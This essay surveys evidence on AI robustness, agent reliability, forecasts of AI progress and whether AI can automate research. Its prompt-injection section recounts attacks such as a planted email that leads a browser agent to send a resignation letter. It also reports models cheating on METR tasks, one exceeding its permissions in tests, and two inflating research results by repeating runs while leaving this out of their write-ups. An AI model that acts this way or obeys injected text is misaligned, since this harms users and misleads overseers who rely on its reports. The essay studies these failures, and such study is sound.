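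Waymo has also recalled its software several times. One recall came after two of its cars in Phoenix, a few minutes apart in December 2023, hit the same pickup, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. Both cars had mispredicted how the pickup would move. A later recall addressed collisions with gates and chains. Another, in December 2025, followed reports that cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, where the school district said that violations had continued after an earlier fix.

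The towed truck is a textbook example of distribution shift, and the second collision shows that every car in a fleet shares the same mistakes. But a recall also corrects every car at once, which has no equivalent for human drivers. When a rare failure appears over millions of miles, engineers fix it, and the whole fleet entirely or mostly stops repeating it.

The crash figures don't show whether the learned driver became robust or Waymo built a safe system around a fragile one, because they don't include how often a car requested help or would have crashed without its map. They are evidence against the idea that the restrictions alone made the service safe, since a system that was safe only on a few carefully chosen streets would probably have done worse as the service grew. In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer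 with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists than human drivers would have had. At 270 million miles, the figures were 93%, 86% and 82%.

Very little of this is evidence about attackers. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Stopping is usually a safe response for a car, though the Cruise case shows that a manoeuvre meant to be safe can do serious harm. Software agents often have no such safe response, because a half-finished database change or a payment sent to the wrong account may be worse than no action.

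### How METR measures agents

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks. It then runs an agent on every task several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Task length here measures difficulty, not how long the agent takes, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

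Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's summary that the best public models in early 2026 could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50% success and about an hour and a half long with 80% success. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models had probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. The ranges are very wide, from 5 to 61 hours for the 12-hour figure, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

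METR's November 2026 update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons on tasks with checkable answers are still growing exponentially, after a period in which they doubled about every four months. Progress was weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

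The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating by models also makes the estimates less certain. When METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it rejected at least 16% as illegitimate. In June 2026 METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It had detected cheating more often in that model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

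### The constant-failure-rate model

Why should the 80% horizon be so much shorter than the 50% one? The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task:

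Chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Turning this round gives the longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability p:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

An agent with a 10-hour horizon gets through any given hour without a fatal mistake about 93.3% of the time, and 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.5. For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, so the horizon is about 3.2 hours. For 99% it is less than nine minutes:

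| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

Ord found that a model with a constant failure rate fitted METR's early data reasonably well, but it fits the newer data less well. Under that model, a 12-hour horizon at 50% success implies a 3.9-hour horizon at 80%, but METR's figure is 1.5 hours. Metavert puts the 80% horizon at between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon across recent AI models, whereas a constant failure rate implies about a third.

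Figures from inside OpenAI depart from the model in the other direction, with success on longer tasks falling less than it predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often agents completed work that the company's researchers delegated to them. In October, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those taking four to eight. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%. This is a rough test, because researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over long tasks only when they look easy.

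Both departures make sense if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every such task, six attempts at each would have produced six successes on only 1 task in 64 and six failures on another 1 in 64. An agent's failures are therefore much less like random slips than they would be under the model. The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A constant failure rate would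 make the longest of these about 15 times as risky as the shortest.

Running an agent repeatedly to improve reliability works well when its errors are random and somebody can recognise a correct result, but it does not help with a task on which the agent always fails.

The model remains a good illustration of how demanding high reliability is, but its 99% figure is probably too generous. METR's own curve has roughly this form:

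Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If h is 12 hours, b must be about 2/3 to give 80% success on tasks that take an hour and a half. The 99% horizon is then about 44 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes under a constant failure rate. Nobody has measured either number. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could completely change the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. If so, the ratio between the horizons will stay roughly constant, and reliability will improve as quickly as capability, but with a delay.

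### Agents at work

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs, with full instructions and success criteria that a program can check. AI systems do worse on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's actual figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

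The comparison exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is a projection from a general index of capability, not a METR measurement. People at work also hand over tasks that are badly described or impossible, and a few of those among short tasks are enough to reduce an 80% horizon to minutes. Naam himself discusses this objection. Still, employers have to allow for such tasks because real work contains them.

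In November 2026, Hong gave six models actual tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Both are technical work at the same company, so an agent's record on one job can be a poor guide to its performance on another. METR found similar unevenness within single tasks when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some problems that no earlier public model had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success in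 open-ended research.

But agents are improving quickly at real work too. At OpenAI, the success rate on delegated tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. They use agents heavily despite success rates below half, presumably because they can check the results and discard bad work. Median usage is worth $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices.

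OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharper improvement on a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only one behaviour. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of ordinary computer use.

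### Prompt injection in products

None of these figures measures how agents perform when someone is trying to make them fail. The main way to do that in practice is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Jailbreaking a chatbot usually yields only text, but an injected instruction can make an agent misuse the user's accounts and files.

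In December 2025 OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser, compared prompt injection to scams and said that it would probably never be fully solved. In one attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker, a planted email led the browser's agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was also pessimistic that month, because a language model takes in commands and data as one stream of text with no firm boundary between them, whereas conventional software can keep the two strictly apart.

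Attacks on browser agents now succeed much less often in tests. When Anthropic began a trial of a browser agent in August 2025, attacks in its tests succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protection and 11.2% with it. By November the company reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards and against an attacker that adapted its attempts. Anthropic added that 1% was still a meaningful risk. An attack placed on a public web page can reach many agents, and at a 1% success rate it would work on about 100 of every 10,000 agents that read the page.

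Companies therefore rely on limits around the model, much as Waymo does. Browser agents ask for confirmation before making a purchase or sending a message, stay off certain kinds of site, and in some modes work without access to the user's accounts. These measures reduce the damage from a successful attack, but each also removes some of the independence that makes an agent useful. Users who have to approve every step may also stop reading the requests.

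Such flaws have reached widely used products. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could have extracted a company's internal data by sending a single email, without anyone clicking on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. The lack of reported victims is weak evidence of safety, because the researchers found the flaw before any known criminal did, and a victim of silent data theft may never find out.

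## Forecasting contests, interviews and surveys

Few people have made forecasts about robustness that are precise enough to check. The best-known come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised in 2021. Its forecasters underestimated progress on three tests of ability and overestimated it on the one test of robustness. Expert opinion is easier to find, but interviewers and pollsters have mostly asked whether advanced AI will be safe, which depends on several things besides robustness.

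### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

Steinhardt's group asked how well the best AI systems would score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams, from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a short video. The fourth benchmark measures robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Mądry and colleagues had attacked.

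The forecasting platform Hypermind recruited 60 to 70 people, who gave a range of possible scores with a probability for each. Hypermind paid them more the better their probabilities matched the outcome. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark over the four years, or about $80 for the average forecaster. These were the results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Within the forecasters' 90% range |
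|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | no |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | yes |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | yes |

The MATH forecast was the worst. The best system had scored 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 52% in 2025. A system almost reached that level three years early. Low pay and Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter, may have made the forecasts worse. They can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

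Steinhardt found the results somewhat worrying. He thought they suggested that the capabilities of machine learning were advancing quickly and its safety properties slowly.

### Robust accuracy after 2022

The record on CIFAR-10 did not pass the level forecast for June 2022 until 2023, when two teams reached 70.69% and 71.07%. It was almost 74% by April 2024 and later rose to 75.28%, where it remained in July 2026. Robust accuracy on the contest's final date in June 2025 was therefore at most 8.7 points higher than in June 2022.

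Scores in mathematics rose much faster. The best score on MATH was 69.6% in June 2023, far above the forecast for 2025. The contrast between these two benchmarks continued past the first year, but the best-known conclusion is still based on that year alone. Steinhardt graded only the MATH and MMLU forecasts for June 2023.

The forecasters' mistake on CIFAR-10 was reasonable. Robust accuracy had been rising by about 7 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have risen from 66% to almost 72% in the roughly ten months before the first deadline. The forecasters expected progress to slow slightly, but it almost stopped.

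### Do safety properties lag behind capabilities?

One missed forecast is weak evidence for a general rule about safety. If each of the four results had been equally likely to land above or below its forecast, exactly one would have fallen short 25% of the time. Only the robustness result would have fallen short about 6% of the time, which is unusual but not remarkable. The result was also within the range the forecasters considered plausible.

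The pattern also depended on the date chosen. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model released on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7%. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the MATH result would also have fallen short of its forecast, and by more than the CIFAR-10 result did.

Forecasts for capability benchmarks sometimes turn out too high too. At the end of 2024, a website called AI Digest asked people to predict scores a year later. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

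| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The shortfall in fixing software faults was almost twice as large as that on CIFAR-10. Epoch AI advised forecasters as a group not to conclude much from the software shortfall, and the same advice seems right for a single year of CIFAR-10 results.

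One point in Steinhardt's favor is that people have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, so an overestimate stands out. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. None of the question categories covered robustness.

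Researchers may also have lost interest in the problem, though the timing fits poorly. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that the field has shifted towards large language models. If CIFAR-10 stalled because people stopped working on it, the slow progress is weak evidence of how hard robustness is. But ChatGPT, which drew much of the attention to language models, appeared in November 2022, after the first deadline. Robust accuracy then rose by more than 4 points in 2023, compared with less than one point in the period the forecasters had misjudged.

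Later work on CIFAR-10 gives mixed evidence on whether robustness had been neglected. Bartoldson and colleagues put a lot of effort into a small improvement on tiny photographs. They trained their best network on 300 million artificial images, using more than 10²¹ calculations, and beat the previous record by less than 3 points. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues then improved that network with little effort (*MeanSparse*, 2024). They measured the average value of each of its internal features over the training images, then replaced any value close to its feature's average with that average. Such small variations carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. The change needed no retraining and hardly affected clean accuracy, so at least one easy improvement had been overlooked.

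A more basic problem with the broader claim is that safety properties don't all improve at the same rate. Anthropic's browser agent became far more resistant to prompt injection within months, much faster than any improvement on CIFAR-10. Steinhardt's contest supports the narrower conclusion that resistance to pixel attacks improved slowly while mathematical ability improved very fast.

### How later writers used the result

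Even so, the conclusion spread in its general form. The popular blog Astral Codex Ten included it in a list of links, according to the page *Jacob Steinhardt* on a wiki about the blog.

The robustness result also came up in discussions of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part in 2022. One commentary on the tournament's AI forecasts argued that safety research was not keeping pace with capabilities, and cited the result as an "isolated, but illustrative" example. In a later online discussion, a reader looked for the forecasts behind a remark of this kind and found only those from Steinhardt's contest.

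When several people repeat one result, it can look like several pieces of evidence. The word "isolated" was a fair warning, but people who cite the commentary instead of the contest can easily leave it out.

### Forecasts about jailbreaks

Robustness to jailbreaks matters more for advanced AI than robustness to pixel changes, but the forecasts are worse. The most specific is a play-money betting market, *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, where people bet on when a leading open-weight model will reliably withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection. To count, a model must have been available for a while without any research paper showing how to break it, and people must generally agree that breaking it is hard. It doesn't have to be perfect, only as secure as ordinary software such as Linux or the Chrome browser.

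| Deadline (1 January) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% |
| 2027 | 51% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2029 | 76% |
| 2030 | 83% |

Very few people traded in this market, so the numbers are closer to a handful of opinions than to a consensus. The 51% for January 2027 already looks far too high, because open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro were still easy to break in 2026, and a model released now could not build up the required record in time. Open-weight models are also especially hard to defend, since anyone who downloads one can train its refusals away.

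The market's question came from a list of about 30 that Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of the early defences for image classifiers, had put to readers of his website. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) asked for a probability on half the questions and a 90% range on the rest, with reminders every January until 2030. Carlini (2025) described the readers who answered as pessimistic about progress on jailbreaks, and tended to agree with them.

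His readers' confidence deserves some suspicion in either direction. On a question about programming contests, they all claimed to be 90% sure of their ranges, but so many of the ranges were narrow that at most half could turn out to be right.

Closed models have done better than this pessimism might suggest. Willison (2026) noted that in June 2026 Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. Anthropic described the jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially narrow. This doesn't affect the market, which covers only open-weight models, but it shows that a forecast about "jailbreak resistance" depends heavily on whether one working attack counts as failure.

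*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the results of AI Digest's survey, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The survey's questions on risk were about how dangerous models would become, as measured by OpenAI's own risk levels, and not about how hard the safeguards would be to break. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that people had mainly underestimated how much language models could help non-experts. Safeguards therefore became important sooner than most of these forecasters expected, even though this group was already unusually worried about AI.

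*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, assumes much greater success against jailbreaks. By July 2027 in the story, a leading company has released a model that could help amateurs build biological weapons if someone stole it and retrained it. But the model resists jailbreaks so well that terrorists get little use from it while it runs on the company's servers. The scenario gives no probability for this detail, so no one can score it as a forecast.

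The assumption is optimistic but not absurd. Two leading models withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks, but experts who could adapt their attempts had already bypassed one model's safeguards on cyber requests. For events to match the story, companies would have to make their models withstand adaptive attacks too by July 2027.

### The AI Impacts interviews

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed five researchers it had chosen because they were relatively optimistic about advanced AI: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. The interviewers asked whether it was valuable to put significant effort into work meant to reduce the risk from advanced AI. Because of this selection, the interviews are useful for the reasons the researchers gave but can't show how common their views were.

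Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, spoke to them on 27 August 2019. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) records how he divided the possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| Safety is so hard that probably nothing can be done | about 10% |
| Researchers solve safety by default, unless they are completely careless | 20–30% |
| Safety work might make a difference | about 60–70% |

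The interviewers' summary gives a weight to each of his reasons for relative optimism. The largest weight, 40%, is for finding the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing. He gave 20% to the expectation that researchers would solve the problem naturally, another 20% to their taking more interest as it came closer, and 10% to his doubts about the most pessimistic version of the problem. The last 10% was for better machine learning making today's hard problems easier. Only this last reason resembles the view that robustness comes with capability, so it would be a mistake to read the 20–30% as the chance that machine learning systems become robust by themselves.

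When robustness did come up, Gleave treated it as a reason for concern. He said that powerful game-playing systems such as AlphaGo badly lacked robustness, and that researchers seemed more interested in impressive results than in reliable engineering. He expected this to change only under strong external or commercial pressure. He thought driverless cars already had a reasonably good safety record because the risks were obvious to everyone. Later evidence supports both observations. Three years later he helped beat the Go program KataGo, and Waymo's crash rates are among the best evidence that a company can make a learned system dependable when it has to.

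Gleave later estimated the chances of robustness itself with Euan McLean, which separates the two subjects in a way the interview did not.

According to *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020), all five expected AI to develop gradually. Shah's main reason for optimism was that gradual progress lets people correct mistakes, because systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail catastrophically. Gleave and Christiano gave similar reasons. Bergal, who conducted many of the interviews, noticed that much of this reasoning was not very technical, even though most of the interviewees were technical researchers. It depended on whether companies would stop and repair a faulty system or patch it just well enough to release it again. She suspected that economists or sociologists might be better placed to answer such questions.

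The disagreement has become easier to study since then, because there are now many faults and repairs to examine. OpenAI restored GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals within two weeks of SecureBio's warning. But Waymo's cars in Austin continued to commit school bus violations after a first fix, and each repair to KataGo stopped the known attack but left it open to a variation. These cases support the interviewees' belief that developers will respond to problems more than the hope that each response will remove the underlying weakness. Gradual progress helps only if people find the right correction after small failures, before a similar weakness causes a large one.

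### What surveys measure

Large surveys of researchers are even less specific about robustness. In late 2023, AI Impacts ran the biggest, with 2,778 respondents, and about 70% of those asked said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. The questionnaire defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI and gave examples from several fields. Someone might agree because they think safety research is neglected, that it is promising, or that the stakes are high, without having any opinion on whether current methods can produce robust systems.

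Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to "extremely bad" results, such as human extinction. Most respondents with professional or academic experience in AI had worked in the field for five years or less, and the organisers recruited mainly through their own newsletter and social media, so the results reflect the opinion of a particular community.

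People have remained very far apart on questions of this kind even after intensive discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 experts and forecasters and asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group said 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

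Beliefs about robustness can't be inferred from either number. A sceptic may expect AI systems to remain easy to fool but doubt that anyone could cause a catastrophe that way. A worried expert may expect them to become highly robust and fear that this will make them more competent at pursuing the wrong goals. A survey of researchers' views on robustness would have to specify the threat model, the standard and the date, as Steinhardt did for CIFAR-10.

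## What robustness implies for when advanced AI arrives

Forecasts of advanced AI often disagree because forecasters are predicting different events. Some mean invention, when a system can first do some very demanding intellectual work. Others mean automated research, when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, or wide unsupervised use, when firms and governments let AI act without a person checking each result. The argument that advanced AI will arrive late because AI systems are fragile may hold for one of these events but not another.

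### Brittleness as a sign of missing understanding

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that deep learning systems match patterns without understanding them. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system that understood its subject would not fail when someone alters an input in a way that leaves the right answer obvious.
2. Current systems do fail in this way, so they lack understanding.
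3. Advanced AI requires understanding, and current methods do not produce it.
4. Advanced AI is therefore far off.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a similar case with MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th if given one.

Plenty of evidence shows that systems fail on inputs people find easy. The weak step in the argument is the third, that very advanced work requires the kind of understanding that prevents such failures. Systems can apparently do such work without it. The Go program KataGo, for example, beats professionals even though it misjudges rings of stones that an amateur would notice.

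Mathematics is now a stronger example. FrontierMath is a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned to be too hard for existing models. Professors and postdocs wrote most of the hardest level, Tier 4. They spent weeks on a question from their own field and reduced the result to an answer that a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, from which Epoch AI had removed seven faulty problems. Astra also solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

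Pantone's remark matters because the brittleness argument would lead us to expect shortcuts. Yet models of this family still fail under attack. The later GPT-6.2 Astra gives harmful biological help in about 3% of single jailbreak attempts. Anyone who inferred from jailbreaks in July 2025 that research-level mathematics was decades away would have been wrong within 14 months.

Another objection, from Adam Gleave and Euan McLean, is that forecasts should already reflect adversarial examples, because researchers have known about them since 2013. They agree that adversarial examples are, other things being equal, a reason to expect transformative AI later, but pushing a forecast back again because of them would count the same evidence twice. On this view, only surprises should change a forecast, and there have been surprises in both directions. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower than forecast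 in 2022, while the best-protected chatbots have become much harder to jailbreak. The objection assumes that forecasters did take brittleness into account, which is plausible for specialists but less so for someone extrapolating from benchmark scores.

### Why cheap checking tolerates unreliable solvers

Mathematics is a favourable field for AI because a wrong answer usually does little harm and a right one is often easy to recognise. If a solver is right with probability p on each independent try, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, the chance of success within n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with repeated jailbreak attempts.

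A solver that is right only 5% of the time has about a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The user never has to look at the failed tries.

Some of the open problems that AI settled in 2026 had solutions that were very easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Levent Alpöge presented in July and credited to Claude Fable 5. The conjecture held that a polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. A mathematician can confirm a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, so the number of wrong candidates that came first doesn't affect the result.

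Whether failures are reported makes a large difference to anyone judging how dependable a model is. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures. They therefore gave five models the same 68 open problems, with $300 to spend on each, and accepted only proofs that the program Lean could verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other models solved none. Astra would nearly always have failed if it had been assigned only one of these problems, but trying all 68 produced two solutions for at most $20,400.

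The arithmetic assumes that tries on the same problem are independent, and they rarely are. If the 5% average comes from a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, 100 tries at each problem will solve about half of the problems, and further tries will add almost nothing. METR's finding that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of tasks of similar length suggests that such splits are common.

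Checkers also make mistakes. If a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction q of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is p / (p + (1 − p)q). For the same 5% solver:

| Wrong answers that pass the check | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |

The real figures will be worse if the solver has trained against the checker and learned which wrong answers pass, as happens with reward models.

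Checking can also cost far more than solving. The average cost of a success is the price of one attempt plus one check, divided by the success rate p. At $1 an attempt and one cent a check, the 5% solver costs about $20 per success. If each check takes $200 of an expert's time, it costs about $4,000. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems whose answers were written proofs. GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, got seven right for $36, and a system that used Astra many times got nine right for $1,888. But thirty experts had to meet for two days to grade all the answers.

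Finally, failed attempts have to be harmless. A mathematician can throw away 99 bad proofs, but nobody can take back 99 bad payments.

### Poor generalisation as the missing ingredient

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees the same weakness in current models as Marcus but expects advanced AI much sooner. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people for driving, which relies on ancient abilities such as sight and movement, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have played the same role. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, not just better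 inherited knowledge. Current training lacks it, so he expects today's methods to improve for a while and then "peter out".

Sutskever also suggests why models score well on tests but fail in odd ways at work. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. Companies choose what to train models on, often with the tests in mind, and the resulting skill does not carry over well to other tasks.

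Sutskever forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2030 to 2045. So believing that something fundamental is missing does not by itself imply that advanced AI is distant. The timing depends on how long the missing idea takes to find, and Sutskever thinks it can be found.

Evidence from 2026 challenges his premise. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Machine Heart reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, while people solved every environment. OpenAI later reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In another test, models played the same board game ten times, and Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially with practice.

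Sutskever could reply that developers trained on similar puzzles once the benchmark was known, which would make Astra another student with 10,000 hours of practice. That explanation is less plausible for learning within ten games, though one board game is a narrow test. Companies may also have already found some of the new ideas he was asking for. If so, he was right that they were needed but too cautious about when they would come. Outsiders can't easily tell, because companies no longer publish many of their methods.

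### Whether AI can automate AI research

Forecasts of very rapid progress depend on research being automated. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who named reliability as an obstacle, along with reasoning and novelty. They expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and two years later that difference is easy to see.

AI already contributes a lot to research tasks where the goal is to improve a number. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that made one component of the protein-folding program AlphaFold run more than 15% faster than the best human version. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy in the least time, in which Claude Fable 5 beat the best known result but also exploited gaps in the rules. Better models also speed up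 the people who use them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of a different ability, inventing a method. Models had to rediscover Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human advance they had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Each had to propose ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

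Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement when both ran for the same amount of time, while Fable 5's did not improve performance. Sol's figure rises to 35% in a more generous comparison that doesn't adjust for its method slowing down training. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, which exploits random variation. If scores vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true performance, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

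The test is good evidence that these two models could not reliably do a whole research project alone and that someone would have had to check their claims, but it is much weaker evidence about how far off automated research is. Epoch AI used only one target, a paper that had succeeded, and many capable researchers given the same brief and budget would presumably have found nothing as good. A company could also run 100 attempts, then rerun the best candidates with fresh random numbers to expose the lucky ones. This would work only if each attempt had some chance of success, and a handful of runs is too few to distinguish a 5% chance from zero.

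The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did better, but this doesn't settle the matter because both had apparently learned about the technique in training. They still fell short of the original result, so their difficulty was partly in carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

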